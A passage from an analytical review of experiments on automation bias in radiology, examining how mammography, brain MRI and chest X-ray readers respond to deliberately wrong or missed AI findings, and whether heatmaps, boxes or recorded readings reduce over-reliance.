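The second name is slightly confusing, because anchoring usually means staying too close to the first thing one learned. In *Biasing influence of mental shortcuts* (2022), radiologists received random information about the chance of cancer before they saw each mammogram, and their estimates followed it. Without that information, the same radiologists read the same mammograms with high accuracy. In the Milan experiment, a reader who rated the case before seeing the AI's answer started from her own judgement, and her error was to move away from it.

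In Milan, the rates at which readers were misled with and without first committing to a rating differed by only four readings out of 180, a smaller gap than one might expect. If we treat every reading as independent, the data are compatible with anything from a 12-point advantage for reading first to an 8-point disadvantage. Six readers are too few to establish whether reading first helps.

The two rates also count different things. Some of the 65 readings in which the reader agreed with the AI may be coincidences, because radiologists often differ by a category and a reader might have chosen the same wrong rating unaided. Coincidence is a much weaker explanation for the 61 revisions, since those readers had first given the correct rating. The 180 readings in that group also presumably include some where the first rating was already wrong, so the reader had no correct rating to abandon. If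 150 of the first ratings had been correct, readers would have abandoned 41% of their correct ratings, not 34%. Making readers commit first may therefore have protected them even less than the raw rates suggest.

Pesapane and colleagues nevertheless propose that radiologists read each mammogram unaided and document their impression before seeing the AI's output. Their counts offer little evidence that this stops readers from being misled. A better reason to do it is that it leaves a record. If a radiologist changes a 4 to a 3 after seeing the AI's rating and the patient turns out to have cancer, the department can see that the radiologist was right at first and changed her rating because of the AI. Without the unaided reading, the file would contain only the 3.

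The more experienced radiologists were again somewhat less likely to follow a wrong rating. When the wrong rating came first, the two least experienced radiologists followed it in 25 of 60 readings (41.7%), and the two most experienced did so in 18 of 60 (30.0%). A single unusually trusting junior could account for the whole difference, and the researchers advise caution about the subgroup results.

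The rates in Milan are not comparable with the much higher error rates in Cologne, where readers gave wrong ratings to most of the cases with wrong suggestions. The Cologne team counted every incorrect rating, whatever its cause, while the Milan team counted decisions that agreed with the AI. The readers also differed, since all six in Milan were breast specialists.

### Did the saliency maps help?

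In the third session, the radiologists saw a saliency map beside each AI rating. Both kinds of error roughly halved.

| | AI's rating first: reader followed a wrong rating | AI's rating second: reader abandoned a correct one |
|---|---|---|
| Without maps | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 61 of 180 (33.9%) |
| With maps | 32 of 180 (17.8%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |
| Odds ratio from these counts | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Reported adjusted odds ratio | 0.56 | 0.61 |

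The explanations did not necessarily cause the improvement, because every reader saw the maps last. By then, each had read the 200 mammograms twice and had spent a session with an AI whose ratings were often one category off. Some readers may have become better at the cases or more suspicious of the AI. Greater suspicion would be a form of trust revision, but its effect would have appeared in the results as a benefit of the maps.

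The usual remedy is to show half the readers the maps in the second session and the other half in the third. A team can also measure how much answers change through repetition alone. In an earlier experiment, *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, four radiologists classified the same images twice, six weeks apart, before the test of explanations began. Another session in Milan with AI ratings but no maps would also have measured the effect of repetition.

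The size of the benefit is uncertain too. When the AI's rating came first, the odds of an error (readings with an error divided by readings without one) were 65/115, or 0.57, without maps and 32/148, or 0.22, with them. That gives an odds ratio of 0.38, where 1 would mean that the maps made no difference. The adjusted odds ratio of 0.56 comes from a mixed-effects model, which allows for the fact that one person's readings resemble each other. An odds ratio of 0.56 would lower the error rate from 36.1% to about 24%, rather than to the observed 17.8%.

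AuntMinnieEurope reports the counts and the adjusted ratios without explaining the gap between them. Adjusting for differences between readers and cases probably doesn't explain it alone, because that normally moves an odds ratio further from 1, and the adjusted figure is closer to 1. The adjusted figure is also surprisingly precise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.44 to 0.71, while the counts alone, with every reading treated as independent, give an interval from about 0.23 to 0.62. On the logarithmic scale used for odds ratios, the reported interval is half as wide, which would ordinarily require about four times as many readings. Comparing each reader's two readings of the same case can narrow an interval, but the readings would have to agree very closely to narrow it that much. Perhaps the statistical model also included readings of unaltered cases, or used a different definition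 of error.

The reduction in the maps session was about a third or a half, depending on which figure is used, and no statistical adjustment can correct for the order of the sessions.

It is also unclear how the maps could have worked. The researchers generated them with Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions of an image that contributed most to a model's output. Such a map can show that an AI relied on the wrong part of the breast. But the researchers had introduced errors in the ratings, and a map is much less useful for judging whether a correctly located lesion should be rated 3 or 4.

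Perhaps the maps still reflected the AI's original rating. If the researchers changed a 4 to a 3 but kept the map from the original 4, the reader would see a bright patch on a suspicious lesion beside a reassuring number, and the mismatch might well make her look again. But when a deployed AI makes its own mistake, the map and the rating come from the same faulty reading and may agree. In that case, the Milan result would overstate what maps can do in a clinic.

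The Cologne experiment gives a further reason for doubt. Its sham AI also displayed a heatmap, which readers could turn on and off, and they still made many errors. Sánchez is sceptical of such explanations in general, because they are approximations computed after the prediction, different methods can explain the same prediction in contradictory ways, and a persuasive explanation may raise trust without helping the clinician tell right answers from wrong ones. Pesapane himself, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, warns that a saliency map can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

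Even with maps, the Milan readers followed the AI in about one in six altered cases. The researchers suggest that some misread the maps, gave too much weight to the AI's apparent confidence or used mental shortcuts under time pressure.

Readers did better on the unaltered cases, where diagnostic accuracy rose from 86.2% in the unaided session to 90.1% with AI and maps, although this gain has the same problem of order. Whether readers would benefit overall depends on how often the AI is wrong. If, pessimistically, every error in the altered cases also turned a correct diagnosis into a wrong one, the gain of 3.9 points on good advice and the loss of 17.5 points on bad advice would cancel out when about 18% of the AI's ratings were wrong. Readers would benefit overall at any lower error rate. Pesapane and colleagues acknowledge that their own rate of 30% is far above that of a deployed system.

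Dratsch and colleagues propose a different safeguard: showing readers how confident the system is in each output. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, describes a system that does this for radiologists reading mammograms, with a reported sensitivity of 93%. That figure measures accuracy, so researchers would still have to compare how often readers reject the AI's wrong answers with and without the display to show that it reduces automation bias.

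### Whether readers found out

Readers in both experiments apparently never learned when the AI was wrong. The Milan team kept the altered ratings secret, and the abstract and press release on the Cologne experiment describe no feedback on individual cases. Readers could notice only that the AI disagreed with them, like the radiographers in Rainey and colleagues' experiment. A reader who trusted the AI might conclude that she had missed something.

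Both experiments therefore measure reliance before any failure has come to light, so they cannot show how radiologists respond to a known failure or whether they develop algorithm aversion. Readers in Cologne overruled some correct suggestions, but nothing indicates that they did so because they had seen the AI err.

Dratsch and colleagues asked readers how accurate they thought the AI was, which is close to asking how much they trusted it. The readers' ratings could show whether they sensed that something was wrong, but not how they would react to proof that the AI had made errors, because readers who miss the errors have no reason to lower their ratings.

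Reading times are weak evidence that readers did not grow wary of the AI. The Cologne team recorded the average time per mammogram for each batch of ten, and it fell during the experiment among both inexperienced and experienced readers, although all the wrong suggestions came after the first batch. Wary readers might have slowed down to check more. But people also speed up as they get used to new software, so faster reading does not prove that they noticed nothing. Dratsch and colleagues planned to use eye tracking next, and *Automation bias in action* (2026) has since used it to study readers facing incorrect AI prompts.

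Pesapane and colleagues recommend teaching radiologists with cases where human and AI disagreed. Such cases would supply what both experiments left out if they included the biopsy result or the next screening mammogram, which may come months or years later.

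## Cancers the AI missed and aneurysms it marked in error

In Cologne and Milan, the researchers decided which ratings would be wrong, whereas commercial software makes its own errors. If the software marks a harmless spot, a reader can examine it and reject the mark, but if the software misses a cancer, she has no mark to show her where to look.

### Missed cancers and false alarms in one experiment

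*Automation bias in action*, a conference abstract by Adnan Taib and colleagues at the University of Nottingham, compares how readers respond when AI misses a cancer and when it raises a false alarm. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then read the same 60 six weeks later with software from the company Lunit. The software scored suspicious regions from 0 to 100 and placed a prompt on every region that scored 10 or more. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the software got wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 of them (perhaps sometimes marking the wrong place instead) and raised a false alarm in another 14. It correctly marked 26 cancers and correctly cleared six healthy women.

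Where the software had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. A typical reader found ten of the 14 cancers alone and only five or six with the software. Unlike the Cologne experiment, this one has an unaided baseline, so the fall meets even the strict definition of automation bias. The fall may overstate the effect on an average missed cancer, because readers working alone found most of these cancers, which left more room for sensitivity to drop. A missing prompt would change little for a cancer that readers can hardly see on their own.

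In these 14 cases, where the software had marked something in a healthy woman, median specificity rose from 21% without the software to 39% with it. A typical reader cleared three of the women alone and five or six with the software. Simple automation bias predicts the opposite, because readers who merely followed the prompts would have recalled more healthy women.

Both changes mean that readers recalled fewer women. The median recall rate fell from 71% to 39% where the software had missed a cancer, and from 79% to 61% where it had raised a false alarm. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues also found that readers recalled fewer women with AI. The Nottingham readers may simply have been more reluctant to recall anyone in the second session, and the design cannot rule this out because the unaided session always came first. General reluctance would also have lowered recall of the 26 cancers that the software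 marked correctly, so those cases could test this explanation. The larger fall for missed cancers suggests that the missing prompts had a separate effect, but the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

Another possible explanation is that low scores reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces a healthy woman's mammogram on which the software placed three prompts, two scoring 35 out of 100 and one scoring 10. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall when they read it alone, but only two did with the software. A reader might well take a score of 35 as reassurance and rely on the software in clearing the woman, even though the researchers counted its output as a false alarm. Comparing readers' responses to high-scoring and low-scoring prompts would show whether they were resisting the software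 or following it.

Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, concludes that readers' scepticism about marked findings is reasonably well calibrated. That seems generous, since the median reader still recalled eight or nine of the 14 healthy women. The test probably encouraged recalls, because two-thirds of the women in it had cancer. Gommers (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, reports that radiologists in the Dutch screening programme recalled only 2.3% of women in 2024.

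### What the eye tracker recorded

The Nottingham team also tracked the readers' eyes and counted fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot. In the cases where the AI missed a cancer, readers made 0.47 fixations per second without AI and 0.44 with it, or about one fewer over a 30-second reading.

A simple model can roughly estimate how much this drop in fixations could matter. Suppose each fixation has the same independent chance of revealing the cancer, and the reader spends 30 seconds on the case either way. If she finds 71% of the cancers with 14.1 fixations, she misses 29%. With 13.2 fixations, she would miss 0.29 raised to the power 13.2/14.1, or 31%, and find 69%. The model predicts a fall of two percentage points, not 32. She would have to make about 60% fewer fixations for her detection rate to fall to 39%.

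The model fails if most of the lost fixations would have landed on the cancer, and an average over the whole reading cannot show whether they would have. The average may also leave out much of what the readers looked at. People usually make about three fixations a second when looking at a picture, so the team probably counted only longer pauses or only certain areas.

Still, many readers may have looked at a cancer and then dismissed it because no prompt supported their suspicion. Eye-tracking researchers call this a decision error. In a search error, the reader never looks at the lesion, and in a recognition error, she looks too briefly to recognise it. A reader who makes a decision error can search as thoroughly as ever, so the rate of fixations may hardly change.

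The readers' fixations also became slightly shorter in one group of cases, falling from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. AuntMinnie reports this change for cases with missed cancers, but the conference abstract reports it for cases with false alarms. Hall quotes a passage from the full paper that supports the abstract, describing "a quicker, more superficial review of FP [false positive] prompts".

The distinction affects the interpretation because readers made better decisions on the false alarms with AI than without it, so shorter fixations accompanied better performance. Pesapane says both changes occurred in the cancer cases and treats them as the mechanism behind the fall in sensitivity, which the data do not establish.

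Shorter fixations may also reflect easier cases rather than carelessness. In *Visual search behaviour of readers interpreting mammograms with known different difficulty*, Jiang, Trieu and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 readers looking at 60 mammograms. Fixations were shortest on cases that were easy for both radiologists and an AI model, and longest on those difficult for both. The Nottingham readers may have found the false-alarm cases easier the second time.

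### Better accuracy with a narrower search

A 2025 Dutch-led study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, reported much better results. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 breast screening radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, with and without Transpara, a commercial AI product. The radiologists' accuracy, measured by the area under the curve (AUC), rose from 0.93 without AI to 0.97 with it. AUC is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, but neither of these changes was statistically significant.

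The readers searched less widely with the software. Their fixations covered 9.5% of the breast area, down from 11.1%, while the time they spent looking at actual lesions rose from 4.4 to 5.4 seconds. Total reading time hardly changed.

This is compatible with the Nottingham result because Gommers and colleagues averaged over all their cases, and their software was usually right. In AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard researcher who wrote an editorial accompanying the study, points out that the software alone did better than the readers who used it, so they could have trusted it more. If the marks are usually right, readers gain from looking longer at the marked places, even though they may miss an occasional cancer elsewhere.

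For example, suppose hypothetically that the software had missed five of the 75 cancers, and that readers' sensitivity on those five had fallen by 32 points, as it did on the missed cancers in the Nottingham test. A gain of about eight points on the other 70 would still have produced the average gain of 5.5 points. In the Nottingham test, the software missed 14 of 40 cancers, so readers would have needed a gain of 17 points on the other 26 to keep their average sensitivity the same.

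Transpara's display also differed. It first gave an overall risk category for the examination and showed its marks only when the radiologist clicked a button. *Mammography Study* (Hall, 2025) quotes the researchers' suggestion that radiologists began with their usual search and turned to the marked regions after clicking. That could protect readers somewhat against the software's misses, but an average over all 75 cancers cannot show whether it did. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers says that low scores probably reassured radiologists and helped them move faster through clearly normal cases, but a low score on a cancer could falsely reassure them.

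AI prompts do not always narrow a reader's search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025) showed three radiologists 180 chest X-rays with boxes that the researchers had prepared but described as AI output. When a lesion was correctly marked, the radiologists' gaze reached it 1.3 seconds sooner with the boxes than without them, but they also spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image and covered about ten percentage points more of the lungs. However, they all read the images with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later, so some of the longer, wider search may have come from seeing the images for the first time.

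The chest X-ray pilot is more useful for showing how much readers differ. In 12 cases, the image showed a lesion but had no box. One radiologist got eight of these right without the box display and only two with it. The other two did slightly better with the display, going from seven to eight and from five to seven. The average fell by one case, which doesn't reflect any individual reader's change. The radiologist whose score fell also read images of 12 healthy patients that the AI had falsely marked, and correctly cleared only two with the boxes displayed, compared with seven without them. This reader was by far the fastest, typically spending about five seconds on an image with a correctly marked lesion, while the others spent 13 to 15.

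### False alarms on brain scans

A brain aneurysm is a bulge in the wall of an artery in the brain. About 2% of people have one, and if it bursts, the bleeding can disable or kill them. In Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine radiologists examined 20 magnetic resonance scans of brain arteries. A commercial program, mdbrain, had marked at least one false aneurysm on ten scans and only real ones on the other ten. The false marks were on harmless features such as loops in a blood vessel.

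Each radiologist read every scan twice, with an average of 45 days between sessions. In each session they read one set of scans with the AI and the other without it, so practice is a much weaker explanation for the results than in Nottingham. But the researchers first showed them five examples in which the AI was right, partly to build trust in it. They also told the radiologists to look at the AI's marks before the original images. Both choices probably made the false marks more persuasive.

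The radiologists rated each section of artery from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm). They also recommended either no follow-up, another MRI scan, or digital subtraction angiography, an invasive X-ray examination of the arteries. The three readers in each experience group gave a total of 30 ratings of falsely marked spots.

| Readers | Spots rated "certainly no aneurysm", without and with AI | MRI recommendations, without and with AI | Mean reading time per scan, without and with AI |
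|---|---|---|---|
| Residents with 6–12 months of neuroradiology | 19 and 7 | 9 and 21 | 228 and 164 seconds |
| Board-certified radiologists | 18 and 14 | 7 and 9 | 157 and 126 seconds |
| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 19 and 19 | 8 and 6 | 154 and 118 seconds |

Only the residents' ratings and recommendations changed significantly, but each group had just three readers, so the smaller shift among the board-certified radiologists could still be real.

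Without AI, the residents had at least some doubt about 11 of the 30 spots and recommended ten follow-up examinations, one of them invasive. With AI, they had some doubt about 23 spots and recommended 22 follow-ups. They seem to have recommended one almost whenever they could not rule out an aneurysm, so a false mark could lead to another scan just by making a resident less sure that there was no aneurysm, even if it did not convince her that there was one.

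Diagnostic accuracy reflects only part of this effect, because Kim and colleagues counted ratings of both 1 and 2 as "no aneurysm". A resident who moved from "certainly not" to "probably not" and ordered an MRI was still scored as correct. By this measure, the residents' specificity fell from 81% to 66%, which was not a statistically significant change. They also gained more than anyone else from the software's correct marks, with their sensitivity rising from 69% to 100%.

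Experience may help reconcile these results with the Nottingham ones. The neuroradiologists in Munich were no more suspicious of the falsely marked spots with AI than without it, and the Nottingham readers were also mostly experienced. Still, two readers told the Munich team that they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted that it was an aneurysm. They would then be relying on the software more than they trusted it.

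Kim and colleagues did not test how readers respond when the software misses an aneurysm. Many of their readers assumed that the makers of a commercial product had tuned it to miss very little, and showed little concern about what it might miss. Yet the sensitivity of such programs in earlier studies ranged from 67% to 100%. The readers also finished each scan an average of 43 seconds sooner with AI. If they saved that time by looking less carefully at unmarked arteries, they would be more likely to overlook an aneurysm the software had missed.

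### Which errors a reader can learn from

The Nottingham team suggests that companies should concentrate on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms, but it also warns against adding prompts. Median reading time was 25 seconds for cases without prompts and 34 seconds for those with four or more, though cases with many prompts may have been harder. The two recommendations conflict unless the software improves, because the easiest way to miss fewer cancers is to also mark regions that look less suspicious. The Munich residents did not dismiss false alarms, which is a further reason for caution.

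False alarms and misses also give readers different chances to revise their trust. A reader who examines a mark and finds a harmless loop in an artery has some evidence that the software is wrong. But if she overlooks a cancer because the software did not mark it, she won't learn of the error until the cancer is found some other way, perhaps years later. Daily experience could therefore make readers more sceptical of marks without reducing their trust in unmarked images. In the Nottingham experiment, readers most needed to be sceptical when the software failed to mark a cancer.

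Pesapane recommends that radiologists write a brief note each time they overrule the AI or change their own reading to match it, so that after a year they can see where it fails. But a radiologist who sees the AI's clean result before reading the images, and agrees with it, has no disagreement to note. This is another reason to record her own reading first.

Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna, in an editorial that Hall quotes, proposes that each hospital regularly test its software on a separate set of cases representative of its own patients. She worries that radiologists used to a good system may not notice when an update to the AI or the mammography machine changes its performance. Such a test can find AI misses that no reader noticed, if the hospital knows which patients had cancer, but measuring the miss rate precisely requires many cancer cases. If the software misses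 ten cancers out of 100, the margin of error on that 10% is about six percentage points either way, so a modest deterioration after an update could easily go undetected.

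## Wrong advice on chest radiographs under different displays and explanations

Hospitals can often choose how diagnostic software presents its answer to the radiologist. The answer may stay in the patient's file or disappear after the reading, and it may come with a box around the suspicious spot or an explanation of how the software reached it. Several teams have used chest X-rays to test whether these choices help clinicians notice wrong advice. Most collected their data between 2020 and early 2023, so the tools they imitated are several years old.

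### Keeping, deleting or boxing the AI's result

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart. Each time, they decided whether the patient needed a CT scan for a possible lung lesion. Half the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists worked alone in the first session. In the other three, they saw the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" in the corner of each image and heard the experimenter read it aloud.

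Atalay chose all of the sham AI's answers and kept them the same in every session, though the radiologists believed that each session tested a different AI program. The answers were wrong on 12 images, where four cancers were labeled normal and eight healthy patients abnormal. They were right often enough to deserve some trust, since a radiologist who always followed them would have found 41 of the 45 cancers.

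Only the instructions and the display changed between the three AI sessions. In one, the researchers said that the AI's results would stay on file, and in another, that the results would be deleted. In the last, the results stayed on file and a box outlined the suspicious area on every image that the AI labeled abnormal.

| Session | Cancers missed when the AI said "normal" (4 cases) | Scans recommended for healthy patients when the AI said "abnormal" (8 cases) |
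|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong advice misled the radiologists in all three AI sessions. The left-hand column matters more because a missed lung cancer may kill, while an unnecessary scan costs money and exposes the patient to some radiation.

The differences between the three AI sessions are much less certain. Bernstein and colleagues analysed only five of the six radiologists because the other suspected that the experimenter was studying his or her behaviour. Each session therefore had only 20 readings of cancers the AI missed and 40 of healthy patients. The percentages come from a statistical model, but they correspond to radiologists missing the cancer in roughly one of the 20 readings without AI and in four to seven with it.

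Deleting the result lowered the rate of unnecessary scans from 86.0% to 80.5%, or about two readings out of 40. The paper reports this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.03), which is surprising for so few readings. If two readings changed and each was equally likely to change in either direction, both would change in the same direction half the time by chance. The difference in missed cancers between keeping and deleting the result was not significant even by the paper's own calculation.

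Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists are less willing to contradict an AI when the disagreement will be on record. Two of the Munich readers of brain scans gave a similar legal reason for following up marks they doubted. If the effect is real, radiologists rely more on an AI when its answers stay on file, even though they don't trust it more. But nobody in the experiment could be sued, so it provides only weak evidence for or against the idea.

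The box seemed to reduce missed cancers from 33.0% to 20.7%, which is odd because the AI called those images normal and they had no box. The researchers attribute this to boxes on the other images saving effort, which left the radiologists with more attention for the images without one. That may be right, but the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists had already read every image three times. Practice could account for the improvement, although an average of almost four months between sessions would have dulled their memory of particular images. The difference is also only two or three readings.

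Bernstein and colleagues believe that the experiment understates the harm in practice, partly because they gave wrong advice on cases that radiologists were likely to get right. That was true of the four cancers, which the radiologists almost never missed alone, but not of the eight healthy patients, for whom the radiologists alone recommended a scan in half of the readings. The choice of cancers could also have made the effect look larger, because bad advice can lower accuracy further when a reader finds nearly every cancer alone. All six radiologists are also authors of the paper, though they learned its real purpose only at the end.

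### The same advice from a machine and from a colleague

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested whether physicians treat advice from an AI differently from advice from a radiologist by giving them identical advice under either label. The online experiment included 138 radiologists and 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant saw eight X-rays with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis, which was right in six cases and wrong in two.

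Human experts had prepared all the advice. Some participants read that it came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and others read that it came from Dr S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. The instructions described both as performing on a par with experts in the field.

For each case, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with the findings, how useful the findings were, how much they trusted the source and whether they would consult it again. Gaube and colleagues combined the four ratings into one quality score. Radiologists scored the advice about half a point lower when they thought it came from the AI. The other doctors' scores did not differ significantly by source.

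Yet the label made no significant difference to the diagnoses of either group. Radiologists followed the AI and a colleague about equally, although one would have concluded from the questionnaires alone that they relied less on the AI. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or that some radiologists gave the answer they thought was expected of them.

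The scoring makes this a good test of reliance. When the advice was wrong, doctors counted as correct if they disagreed with it, whatever diagnosis they proposed instead. The "accuracy" reported for those cases is the share of wrong advice that doctors rejected, and it probably overstates their diagnostic skill.

Radiologists sensed a problem with the wrong advice, rating it one point lower than right advice, compared with 0.4 points lower among the other doctors. Even so, 38 radiologists (28%) accepted both pieces of wrong advice, 39 (28%) rejected both, and 61 accepted one. Overall, radiologists accepted half of the wrong advice, and the other doctors accepted about 62%.

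Gaube and colleagues call radiologists who accepted both pieces of wrong advice "susceptible" and those who rejected both "critical". Two cases are too few to show that these are lasting traits. If every radiologist had decided each case by coin toss, about a quarter would have accepted both pieces and a quarter would have rejected both, which is close to what happened. This may be why none of the participant characteristics the researchers measured, including experience and attitude to AI, significantly predicted who was susceptible. A department that used a test like this to identify susceptible doctors would mostly be selecting them by chance.

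The harm from wrong advice also depended on the case. It was large on X-rays where the disease lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, places that readers are known to overlook. A doctor who has not thought to check behind the heart has no reason to doubt an AI that reports nothing there.

The radiologists' lower opinion of AI advice did not reappear two years later. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) again varied whether advice was labelled as coming from an AI or a colleague, this time with 222 physicians and only correct advice. Radiologists rated the advice almost identically under the two labels (0.02 points higher for AI), and were slightly more confident in their own diagnoses when it carried the AI label. Attitudes may have changed between the experiments, or radiologists may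 be harsher on AI when some of its advice is wrong.

### A box on the image or a typical example

The 2023 experiment also tested a simple explanation, an annotation on the X-ray showing where the suggested condition was visible. It improved non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.7%. Radiologists' accuracy improved by 3.4%, which was not statistically significant. Both results are for correct advice, so they don't show whether the annotation helps when the advice is wrong.

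In 2024 the radiologist Paul Yi and his colleagues published an experiment that covered both situations. They reused the eight cases from 2021 and recruited 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each physician looked at the X-ray, then saw the advice of a fictitious AI tool, which was again wrong in two of the eight cases. The advice came with a confidence score, which the researchers picked at random between 65% and 94%.

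One group saw a box around the region that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. Researchers call this a local explanation, because it explains one particular answer. The other group saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease next to the patient's, with a note that the AI had found the two similar. This is a global explanation, because it describes the tool's general method of comparing each new image with typical examples.

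| | Box (local explanation) | Typical example (global explanation) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Boxes helped physicians use correct advice. When the advice was wrong, physicians shown boxes and those shown typical examples both gave a wrong diagnosis about three times out of four. The 2.5-point gap between the groups could easily be chance. If we treat every reading as independent, the data are compatible with boxes being anything from 11 points worse than typical examples to 6 points better. No group received advice without an explanation, so we can't tell from this experiment whether either kind of explanation was better than none.

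Yi's team also measured how quickly physicians settled on an answer that agreed with the AI. The researchers call this "simple trust", but it is closer to reliance because it describes what physicians did with the advice. Physicians agreed with the AI faster when they saw a box, whether the advice was right or wrong. This is probably because a box directs attention to one area, and a physician who finds something there that could be pneumonia may stop looking.

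The type of explanation, however, had no significant effect on how useful the physicians found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses. A company that asked its users which display they found more useful would therefore not have learned which one they checked less carefully. In an RSNA press release, Yi urges developers to consider how different explanations might affect reliance.

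Boxes may still be the better choice of the two. Physicians did 7.5 points better with boxes than with typical examples when the advice was right and 2.5 points worse when it was wrong, so boxes would be better overall unless the AI was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. Even if the true loss were 11 points, the AI would have to be wrong in about 40% of cases before typical examples became the better choice. These calculations treat every wrong diagnosis as equally serious, and a few severe errors could change the result. The experiment gives no reason to believe that a box helps physicians catch the AI's mistakes.

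### Heatmaps that pointed at the bones

Perhaps those mistakes were too hard to catch. The boxes marked plausible locations for a plausible disease, so nothing about the explanation looked wrong. An explanation is more likely to help clinicians catch mistakes when the model repeatedly relies on an obviously bad reason.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a 2023 study published in *JAMA*. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants took part. The participants read case histories of real patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can no longer supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. They then judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term narrowing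 of the airways.

Healthcare IT News' *JAMA research* describes a study in which participants judged two cases alone and then six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to also see a heatmap of the areas of the chest X-ray behind each prediction. The Hospitalist reports 226 participants with heatmaps and 231 without.

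The researchers built one biased model by training it to predict a patient's age and presenting its output to the clinicians as a prediction of pneumonia. It rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over. The heatmap revealed this bias by highlighting signs of age such as low bone density. The University of Michigan's caption to one of these heatmaps describes coloured patches on the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae, all outside the lungs. Another model associated being overweight with heart failure, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023), and its heatmap highlighted body fat.

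Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time.

| Change from unaided accuracy | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 2.9 points higher | 4.4 points higher |
| Biased model | 11.3 points lower | 9.1 points lower |

Accuracy fell to 61.7% with the biased model and no heatmap. With heatmaps it was about 64%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

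This result counts against heatmaps more than anything in the mammography experiments, because the map in Michigan showed exactly what was wrong, whereas the maps in Milan were of little use for judging a shifted rating. To benefit from the Michigan map, a clinician had to look at it, realise that pneumonia is not found in the spine, conclude that the prediction was worthless, and then reach the right diagnosis without it. Jabbour makes a similar point, that clinicians have to understand an explanation before it can help them.

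Heatmaps are also often vague. Rainey and colleagues cite research that found they were broadly similar to the areas experts pick out, but coarse and lacking in detail. Clinicians who are used to some stray colour on good heatmaps may well not see it as a sign that a heatmap is wrong.

Clinicians might still learn to spot such a bias with experience. In the survey, they saw only three predictions from a biased model, mixed with three sound ones, and they weren't treating patients. A doctor who used the age-based model for a month might notice, with or without a heatmap, that it diagnoses pneumonia in nearly everyone over 80. If she also found out what her patients actually had, she could ignore the model for older patients and keep using it for younger ones.

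### Changing one's mind after a heatmap

An average taken at the end of a case can't show which part of the AI's output changed a clinician's mind. The experiment by Rainey and colleagues can, because their student and qualified radiographers answered before the heatmap, after it, and again after the AI's diagnosis. (The X-rays showed limbs rather than chests, and although the paper appeared in 2025, the participants did the test in 2021.)

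| Examinations | Correct with the image alone | Correct after the heatmap | Correct after the AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Abnormality present | 62.7% | 58.5% | 70.3% |

On examinations with an abnormality, participants were significantly less accurate when they saw only the heatmap meant to explain the AI's diagnosis. When they then saw the diagnosis, their accuracy rose by more than it had fallen. The heatmap may have lowered accuracy because it was shown first, since a coloured overlay may be more puzzling without a diagnosis. In a hospital, the two would normally appear together.

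When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 points over the whole sequence, which was not statistically significant. Accuracy fell by 9.6 points among students and 4.3 among qualified radiographers. Students also reported changing their minds more often after the AI's diagnosis, in 32.7% of their answers compared with 19.3% for qualified radiographers.

Working alone, participants did better on the examinations that the AI got wrong (62.3%) than on those it got right (49.2%). The AI and the humans apparently found different images difficult, so by working together each could catch the other's errors. It also means that the AI tended to give wrong answers on the examinations where participants had most reason to keep their own judgement.

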